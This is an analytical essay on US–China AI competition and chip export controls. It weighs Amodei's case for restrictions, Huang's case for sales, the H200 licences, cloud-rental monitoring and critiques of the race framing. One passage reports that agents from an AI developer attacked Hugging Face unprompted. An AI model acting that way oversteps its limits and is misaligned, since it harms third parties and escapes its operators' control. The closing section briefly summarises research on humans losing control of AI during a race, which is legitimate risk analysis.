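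More generally, very large harms can justify opposite policies. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed US companies were close to AGI. If that risk is real, a policy designed to produce an overwhelming American lead also has a small p and an enormous L. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gives this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek. The comparison is grotesque, but Liu uses the same kind of argument as Amodei to reach the opposite conclusion.

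One reply is that a refusal is easier to undo than a sale. BIS can refuse a licence this year and grant it next year, but it can't recall chips already running in a Chinese data centre. This is a good reason to hesitate before a large sale, but a weaker one for permanent restrictions, particularly if they push China to build its own chip industry, which would also be hard to undo.

### The time window

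Delaying tighter controls does more harm if AI speeds up its own development. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, and in its full form models would build their successors without human help. According to Anthropic, a developer with more compute runs more experiments and finds better methods. Those methods produce better models, which then do more of the research on the next ones.

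A given lag in months also matters more when progress is faster. Suppose developers normally advance one model generation in six months, and automation raises this to three. A company six months behind would then be three generations behind instead of one. Sacks concluded from his estimate of the lead that "every month counts", and on this view he is right. Chips that reach China this year could be used next year to run models that do AI research.

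In January 2025, Amodei wrote only that there was "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable one. He described two scenarios for 2026 or 2027. If China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. By May 2026, Anthropic had dropped the hedge and wrote that an advantage in compute compounds into a durable lead.

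Its paper describes the two worlds as scenarios for 2028. In the better one, Washington closes the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies use that lead to set rules and repair their software. In the worse one, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing puts them to work faster across its economy and military, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services abroad.

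Nobody has shown that a lead of months would become decisive. For that to happen, automated research would have to speed up progress a great deal, rivals would have to be unable to copy the results, and the leader would have to turn better models into lasting power before the others caught up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it's less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities. Copying is also a serious problem for the argument, because Chinese spies might steal a model's weights. China would still need chips to run the model at scale, which gives supporters another reason for controls. The idea of a decisive lead is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own paper, which objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

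Astral Codex Ten points out that Chinese leaders don't seem to believe in recursive self-improvement, or they would be less relaxed about being a year or two behind. Those leaders may be wrong. Supporters of controls can also repeat the precautionary argument that a reasonable chance of a decisive lead is enough to justify controls, even without proof.

Export controls work slowly, which is a harder problem for advocates of tightening them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview recorded before DeepSeek released R1, Lennart Heim of RAND explained that the controls limit how many chips a country can accumulate over several years, but don't immediately stop anyone from training an advanced model. If the decisive period is only months away, new restrictions will come too late to matter much. They make more sense if it is a few years off. Chhabra's own estimate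 fits this longer timeline better, since he described hardware as America's advantage "for the next several years" in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

### Slowing down at home

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked American developers to slow down and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

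The second step depends on China. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants to slow China and make the lead as large as possible, so that American companies can slow down safely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation.

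He wrote in the second part of the essay, on 30 November, that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The extra year or two he hopes for is at least as long as that lead and may be four times as long. The 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's better scenario would cover it. Without such a lead, a slowdown of that length would need China's agreement.

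Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He instead wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and chip controls on China don't reduce the pressure from them.

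ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would use up less of the lead than Amodei assumes. Chinese developers stay close behind American ones partly by learning from their models and published ideas. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. China's own research would continue, so this wait probably wouldn't offset the American delay completely, and limits on American compute would still reduce the lead. But if ChinaTalk is even half right, the United States could begin slowing down before tightening the controls further.

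Qian complains instead that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to "How far ahead is far ahead?" Without a figure, officials can always call the lead too small and keep postponing restraint at home while they tighten controls on China. Supporters could answer her by stating how large a lead they would need before accepting a slowdown, and how long a slowdown they would accept. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months comes close, but the company presents it as a goal and doesn't say how much of a slowdown that lead would allow.

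The same fear of China can also be a reason not to slow AI development at all. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump described calls for the government to slow AI as part of a conspiracy that could let China overtake the United States. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's third step requires Beijing's cooperation, which is bound to be difficult to seek while withholding chips.

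Anthropic believes the US lead will help, because China has more reason to negotiate with a country well ahead of it. Bessent has similarly claimed that Beijing was interested in discussing limits on AI because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is a US official's interpretation of China's motives. Chinese leaders have also publicly expressed alarm about AI, so they may have wanted the talks anyway.

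### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. Restrictions on Chinese developers protect Anthropic's sales, and chips that don't go to China may be easier for American companies to buy.

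Anthropic replies that it has given up money for its principles. Chhabra told the Senate about the limits it placed on access to its models in September 2025, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying the company has several times sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead. Thezvi accepts that this is sometimes true but says that at other times Anthropic doesn't do the right thing. Heim, who worked at a research institute, reached similar conclusions about the chips, which also supports the argument.

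Anthropic's commercial motive matters more for the evidence than for the argument, which can be right regardless of who makes it. Anthropic is the source of the distillation counts and of some of the claims about AI building AI. Outsiders can't check most of those figures, so a policy that relies on them needs confirmation from a source with less to gain.

### What would count against the position

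Amodei argued for strict controls two weeks before R1 appeared, in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), which he wrote for the Wall Street Journal with the former White House official Matt Pottinger. After the release, he said DeepSeek's success made controls more important, while many people took it as proof that they had failed. He later told ChinaTalk that people who hadn't followed the field saw a cheap Chinese model and missed the long trend of falling costs behind it.

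He reasoned that training costs were falling fourfold a year and that DeepSeek's V3 was perhaps half as good as the best American models on the scaling curve, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much to train as American models from a year before. He thought V3 was no cheaper than that. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. Some of those chips had probably reached China legally before the rules tightened. Heim had already made a similar point about the first controls, which let Nvidia sell China a nearly equivalent chip for a year. DeepSeek's success was therefore weak evidence of what would happen once the controls took full effect.

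This argument is reasonable, because if better methods get more out of each chip, withholding a chip denies China more than it did before. But Anthropic also treats Chinese weakness as support for the controls. Its 2028 paper cites Chinese executives' complaints about a chip shortage as evidence that the controls work, and attributes the success of Chinese models that come close to American ones to loopholes and distillation. By this reasoning, Washington should keep the controls if Chinese developers do badly and tighten them if they do well. Neither of the paper's two scenarios considers that China might stay close after Washington closes the loopholes, or fall behind even if Washington sells it more chips.

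Amodei made some testable predictions. He expected the gap in computing clusters to grow greatly with the next generation, and 80,000 Hours' estimate of the American advantage suggests that it did. He also wrote that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end quickly. That prediction looks wrong so far. Almost two years later, Moonshot and Alibaba are still releasing strong models, and the best Chinese models remain only months behind American ones.

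The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers a better test, because it is meant to close one of the loopholes that Anthropic blames. If Chinese developers' share of the world's AI compute falls over the next two years and distillation becomes harder, but the lag stays at about six months, compute will look much less decisive than it must be for the argument to hold. The argument would also be weaker if China bought large numbers of H200s and the lag did not shrink. Supporters would have to say beforehand how much smuggling they would accept as an excuse. Otherwise they could attribute every good Chinese model to undetected chips, which would be hard to disprove because the government has poor information about chips.

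China's use of its next models might show whether falling behind would be as bad as Amodei says, which measuring the lag cannot show. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese developer to match Mythos within months. If one does and the model gives the Chinese state little help with cyberattacks or weapons, Amodei and Anthropic should lower their estimate of the harm from falling behind.

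## The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, sees the same small and uncertain gap as Amodei but concludes that the United States should sell China more chips. He made this argument to Congress again on 1 December 2026. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that members of the Trump administration back his position. Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have both defended selling China chips below the top grade.

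Huang accepts that national security must limit sales, but he has wanted looser limits than the government would allow. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia once asked to sell its Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed.

### What supporters of sales argue

Huang has long said that China is close. In 2025 he first said it was "right behind us" and later "nanoseconds" behind. He was speaking loosely, but other people's estimates of the US lead have shrunk too. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the lead from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". Huang's argument depends less on the exact size of the gap than on the failure of years of controls to keep Chinese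 models far behind.

Huang also argues that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, and that if Nvidia can't sell to them, Huawei will. Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* quotes him as telling Congress that restrictions can give Huawei "a protected home market to build scale". He compared this to 5G, where Huawei grew large in China and then sold mobile network equipment around the world. In July 2025, Sacks similarly said that selling China a weaker Nvidia chip could stop Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to itself.

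Software makes it hard for AI developers to switch chips. Most write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and moving finished code to another company's chips is slow and expensive. Prospect's *Jensen Huang* says that 1.5 million Chinese developers have reportedly signed up to use Nvidia's tools. Developers who use CUDA help improve it by finding its faults and building on it, and Huawei would get the benefit of that work if they switched to its chips.

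The last step in the argument is that Washington gains political leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, because it can threaten to cut off the supply. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". AsiaOne reports that Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's. This step needs separate evidence, because Nvidia could keep a large share of the Chinese market without Washington gaining any influence over Beijing.

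### Whether controls build up Huawei

People who don't sell chips also object that export controls make China more self-reliant. Mueller, who directs a research group called the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. He points to the $47 billion fund for the chip industry that China launched in May 2024.

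However, the Chinese government already wanted its own chip industry. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. The controls did change what Chinese companies wanted. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software because they could buy Nvidia's chips, but afterwards they had to consider using it.

More customers help Huawei only if it can make more chips for them. Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* argues that it can't make many more soon, because it lacks the best chipmaking tools. Miller expects the total computing power of Huawei's 2027 output to reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, Nvidia's return would take few sales from it, and the American chips would add to China's total computing power. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer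 period, since Huawei can use its revenue from current sales to build more factories.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, allows a rough test. It estimates the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies under two scenarios. In the first, Chinese companies rent chips from large US cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces strict controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

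| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is right that American supply keeps Chinese production slow and that denial speeds it up, these estimates put the US compute advantage in 2030 at fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still give the larger advantage in 2027. His case would have to rest on the years after 2030, or on the value of revenue, software and influence. The first scenario concerns renting rather than selling, so it fits his position imperfectly.

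### Whether dependence gives Washington influence

Selling chips to China gives Washington influence only if Beijing lets the country become dependent on them. In a January post quoted by AsiaOne, Amodei wrote that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another". He thinks this will take them many years, and that American chips would give them a big boost in the meantime. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) also criticises the assumption that governments will readily trade sovereignty for access to American technology.

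Huang made a similar point in July 2025, when he told CNN that China's military wouldn't build its systems on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He meant this as reassurance about military use, but a Chinese official choosing chips for the country's banks or AI laboratories could reason the same way.

Talking openly about leverage makes this worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's comments insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

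Beijing has leverage too. Business Standard's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026) describes China's dominance in gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in products from semiconductors to ammunition. China banned their export to the United States in December 2024 and later suspended the ban under a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. An American threat to stop selling chips could therefore hurt American factories if China responded by restricting these minerals again.

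Supporters have stronger evidence about Chinese companies, which clearly want Nvidia's products. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by late October a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. But the Chinese government decides how much they can import.

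### The H200 as a test

In December 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of H200 chips to China. On 13 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption that it would deny applications with case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as trading "strict exclusion for managed access".

Financial Express lists the conditions on the exports. They could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips entered the United States on their way to China, the government could charge a 25 percent tariff on them, which in effect gave it a share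 of the revenue. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The volume limit was tied to Nvidia's American sales, so it could rise even if China's ability to make its own chips did not change.

Beijing was reluctant from the start. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible, which matches Kessler's testimony that month.

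Some H200 chips later reached China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. A source cited by CNA said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

CNA also reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip server cost roughly $300,000, or under $40,000 a chip. At that price, Nvidia's sales would amount to about 65,000 chips, around a tenth of the reported stockpile. Nvidia may not yet have booked the rest as sales, or the sources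 may be wrong. Even for legal, licensed chips, outsiders' estimates of how many have gone to China could be several times too high or too low.

On 17 November, while Huang was out of the job, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. The decision may have changed little. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had already largely refused deliveries (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that shipments had resumed, although Huang was back and the January policy still allowed licences. Senator Tom Cotton was promising to pass tighter controls "one way or the other".

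The episode counts against the dependence argument, since Washington offered the chips and Beijing mostly declined them. Huang could answer that the offer came too late, after years of restrictions had given China reason not to rely on American suppliers. That may be true, but it supports having sold chips in 2022 and doesn't show that selling them now would win back the market.

Beijing's choice of which chips to admit is even more awkward for supporters of sales. CNA cites a July report in The Information that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models. The officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, or running finished models. Sales on those terms would help Chinese developers train better models, the task for which China's own chips are weakest, while taking little business from Huawei.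 That is close to the opposite of what Huang and Sacks want.

### What a cloud company can see

Another argument for letting Chinese developers rent chips from American cloud companies is that the companies can monitor the machines and switch them off. Washington cannot monitor or switch off Huawei chips that the developers buy and run in China.

The Hindustan Times opinion column *The Jensen Huang Panic* defends the old policy of letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad. It says the policy drew business away from Chinese chip factories and gave the United States "a potential window" on the data going in and out. The column gives no evidence that any agency examined that data.

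A cloud company knows the name its customer gave, how the customer pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and roughly how much data moves in and out. These records can indicate what the chips are doing. Thousands of linked chips running steadily for weeks suggest a training run, while use that rises and falls with the time of day suggests a service for the public. An analyst could also multiply the number of chips by the hours used to estimate the compute that went into a model, a figure Chinese developers often withhold.

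A cloud provider usually can't see what a customer's model is learning, how capable it is or what it is for. Customers can encrypt their data, and the H200 and other recent Nvidia chips can protect data from the machine's owner even during processing. A customer who rents whole machines may run its own software on them without the provider seeing what it does. The customer may also be a front for someone else. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* says that Chinese entities used the cloud to get restricted compute without being detected, and supports requiring providers to verify their customers and report them to the government. What a provider knows doesn't automatically reach an intelligence analyst if the provider has no duty to report it.

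Much of the known renting didn't involve American cloud companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 chips. The US government has less power to demand records from foreign companies than from American ones. CSET identified the involvement of "U.S. persons" in selling a cloud service as the legal basis for controlling it. Some data also bypassed the network, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model there.

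Even a partial view of Chinese AI work through cloud records is better than no view, which is what Washington would have if that work ran on Huawei machines in China. But Chinese developers choose where to run each project, and they would probably keep anything military or secret at home and rent American machines for ordinary commercial work. Officials who relied on cloud records could therefore be reassured while missing the projects that should worry them most.

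The power to cut off a customer is easier to demonstrate. Miller says chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of Chinese technology companies' AI computing power and might have supplied a third in 2027. Some analysts saw this as a source of leverage, but he thinks the Trump administration did little to develop it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 then cut off much of the supply. Developers keep any models they have already trained and downloaded, so a cut-off affects only future work. After losing access once, they also have less reason to depend on it again.

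Rhodium Group's renting scenario comes closest to fitting the information argument, because Chinese customers would rent from large American companies. It would work only if Washington also blocked smuggling and unregulated renting, and if Beijing let Chinese developers use machines that American agencies might be monitoring.

### Who profits, and which mistakes last

Critics say that Huang's advice makes Nvidia richer. In 2025 he estimated China's AI market at $50 billion. Miller adds that if only a few American companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, bought most of the world's AI chips, they could bargain harder over prices. Nvidia therefore gains from having strong Chinese developers as customers. The US government also profits from the sales through the tariff, which gives it a reason to approve them.

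Mueller replies that the leading American AI laboratories want protection from competition, so both sides have money at stake. Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia during Huang's absence, said that the November rule would not affect the company's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. If she is right, Nvidia has less to lose from controls than critics suppose, at least for now. But a shortage also weakens the case for selling, since extra chips for China could leave fewer for American buyers.

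Each side fears a mistake that would be hard to undo. Amodei worries that Washington can't take back chips once they are in China. Supporters of sales reply that chips age and that the H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's best, though CNA notes that Chinese alternatives still can't match it. Huang worries more about losing customers permanently. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

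Uncertainty about Chinese AI makes Huang's position as hard to refute as Amodei's. He can cite strong Chinese models as evidence that the controls have failed, and weak ones as evidence that selling older chips is safe.

The November rule may give better evidence about Huang's claim because it suddenly cut the supply of rented American chips. If Chinese developers soon move their largest training runs to Huawei chips, and Huawei's output grows faster than analysts expected before the rule, his case will be much stronger. If the developers mostly train less or turn to smugglers, the controls will have done more to slow Chinese AI than to build up Huawei.

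## The case against basing policy on a race with China

Amodei and Huang disagree about chips, but both treat AI competition with China as a race the United States has to win. Two other groups question this. One thinks the Chinese government mainly wants factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, so the gap between the two countries' best models is a poor guide to strategy. The other thinks racing itself is the danger, whoever is ahead, and wants the two countries to limit AI development together.

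Both groups tend to doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI, so people often confuse them. But someone who holds the first view may want the United States to compete harder, though in factories rather than laboratories. And someone can want mutual limits while believing that China is racing as fast as it can.

### Wide use or the best model

The historical case for the first view comes largely from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argued that countries gained power in past industrial revolutions more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by inventing it first. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained many more people to use new machine-making methods.

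Chan (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. He told the House select committee that China's AI industry is concentrating on models that are cheap to run, on adoption, and on physical products such as robots and vehicles. One company, Unitree, said it had made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and AGI.

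*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposes two ways that wide use of AI could produce a lasting lead. In the first loop, Chinese developers release open-weight models, other developers adapt them, and the laboratories build on each other's improvements. By the end of 2025, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In the second loop, a factory runs a small model, collects data from its production line and uses the data to improve the model. This takes little compute, so chip controls hardly affect it.

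The evidence for the second loop is thin. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection saves only about $140,000 a year. She also cites Microsoft's estimate that 16.3 percent of people in China used AI in late 2025, against 28.3 percent in the United States, though Microsoft had poorer data on China. Ding himself wrote in 2023 that China was worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it. So even if diffusion decides who benefits most from AI, China may not be winning. The first loop will also weaken if more companies withhold the weights of their best models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

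### What Beijing says it wants

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its main AI plan in 2017. Its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 alarmed Washington, but much of the plan concerned using AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport, public administration and the military. It mentioned general AI only in a list of research topics.

In August 2025, China's State Council issued the AI Plus programme, which sets targets for the use of AI in science, industry and public services. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and compares it to a 2015 programme that promoted the internet in the same way.

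The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is harder to interpret. The government promises in it to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach. Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". Luong says Chinese documents use it for broadly capable systems, without equating them to human intelligence. But CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* defines general AI as matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills, and calls it a key strategic goal of research in both China and the US.

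Chinese leaders have mostly talked about AI as an economic technology. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called it a strategic technology for scientific and industrial change, and the published account does not mention AGI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi gave what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls his biggest speech on AI yet. He committed China to open source, although the podcast's hosts wondered whether the promise would last. He also brought up a debate of 81 BC between scholars and officials over the state monopolies on salt and iron. The hosts discuss three futures for Chinese AI, including full nationalisation.

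Some analysts interpret the same record very differently. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treats DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that the US and China are racing to build AGI, and attributes that goal to both the Chinese government and companies. Official Chinese texts support the claim that Beijing wants research on general AI, but they don't show that it prioritizes general AI over everything else or expects to achieve it soon. A race in the American sense would require both.

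### What the companies want

Qian suggests in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. She mentions an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose customers joke about the hype.

Some Chinese companies are serious about building AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. Even a system that met this definition could do AI research, which is the ability that worries Amodei most.

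Chinese companies have much less money to spend on these ambitions. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate put Chinese investment as high as $98 billion, which is still less than a third of the American figure. Low spending is weaker evidence about Chinese companies' ambitions, though, because they may want to spend more than they can afford.

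Company aims are also getting harder to separate from state aims. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that its valuation is partly based on expected state support. The government could use its stake to push DeepSeek towards practical products, or it could end up paying for Liang's pursuit of AGI.

### Why intentions are harder to establish than capabilities

Chinese leaders' intentions are harder to assess than Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Official statements are evidence of those intentions, but officials write them for particular audiences. A five-year plan guides what ministries and local governments fund, and a speech in Shanghai is partly meant to reassure foreign governments. Officials may be sincere in both and still omit what the leaders say in private. The leaders may also disagree about AGI, or may not have decided.

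Claims about private aims need at least as much caution. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions in public money to compete. One of the officials later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". The Chinese government's use of its resources is better evidence than its speeches or Altman's warnings. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state AGI effort on the American model would need. That leaves open whether it could do so secretly.

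Intentions can also change much faster than capabilities, since a government can adopt a new goal at one meeting but needs years to build a chip factory. American AI policy is a recent example. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". In November 2026, the same administration issued a rule to protect "American Super Intelligence Technology". A Chinese analyst who had relied on Krishnan's statement would have badly misjudged American policy.

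China's priorities have changed too, partly in response to the United States. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan says American restrictions on Huawei and then on AI chips pushed its efforts to build one "into high gear". He now compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project.

This is a good reason for military planners to pay more attention to what a rival can do than to what it says it wants. But if they ignore intentions completely, they will treat every capable country as an enemy and may provoke the response they fear.

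### Whether Beijing would race if it had the chips

The most serious objection to the diffusion argument is that China may be emphasizing diffusion because it is short of chips. A government without enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to play down their importance. Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation to the shortage, and Chan thinks it is both. Transformer quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, as saying that diffusion suits a country with strong industry and plenty of mid-level talent.

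Supporters can reply that China's interest in diffusion is older than the chip shortage. When the State Council wrote its 2017 plan, five years before the October 2022 controls, Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips. This shows the interest is genuine, but not what Beijing would do with plenty of chips today, because few governments were thinking about AGI in 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls began, so Beijing has never had both unrestricted access to the best chips and a clear view of what large language models can do.

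China's response to the H200 is the closest thing to a test of whether it is racing to AGI. When the US government offered China these better chips, the Chinese government limited imports, which it probably would not have done if it were determined to reach AGI first. However, the H200s it planned to admit were reportedly for training models, so it had some interest in frontier AI.

A second objection is that China's diffusion strategy could turn into a push for the frontier. China already has the electricity and engineers for one. Luong adds that many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from AI that learns in the physical world, through robots and factories. If they're right, Beijing wouldn't have to change its strategy, because the diffusion programme would also be an AGI programme. Few American developers or officials are preparing for that possibility.

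One reply is that a state-led Chinese push modelled on the American approach would take time and give some warning, because officials would have to gather scattered chips into a few large sites and decide which companies to favour. This is less reassuring when Chinese developers are only months behind and companies such as DeepSeek are already trying to reach the frontier without waiting for orders from Beijing.

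The diffusion argument also depends on how AI develops. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the belief in San Francisco and Washington that whoever first automates AI research wins, and reports that China is not close to doing so. If that belief is correct, the frontier gap matters more than anything else, and having today's models in every factory would do little to make up for being behind. Ding's history can't rule this out, because no earlier technology improved itself. Chan doesn't dismiss the gap either, since he wants American frontier models to stay ahead.

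### Racing as the danger

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risks, calls the story of a US-China race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction" and argues that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Transformer article, based on research he co-authored, describes how American companies have used the story. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the White House's AI plan and linked it to every policy the company wanted.

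This is good evidence that the story of a race is useful to companies, but they could profit from it whether or not it is true. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China and AI. The claim that China isn't racing has to rest on evidence about China, which supports it fairly well for the government and less well for Chinese companies.

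*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would carry three risks. The United States might lose it. The race could also lead to war, because neither side could measure the other's AI well and each might fear a sudden shift in power. Finally, people could lose control of the AI, because developers in a hurry would have less time for safety research and more reason to keep secrets, and the least cautious of them could decide the outcome for everyone.

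They also criticise the idea, close to Amodei's, that a country should build a large lead and then give up some of it to work on safety. They think this assumes that China would let the lead grow without attacking, and that the US government would choose to slow down once it was ahead. Amodei could answer that a country with no lead has even less room to slow down. But he would still need some reason to expect Washington to use its lead this way, and the Trump administration has given him little.

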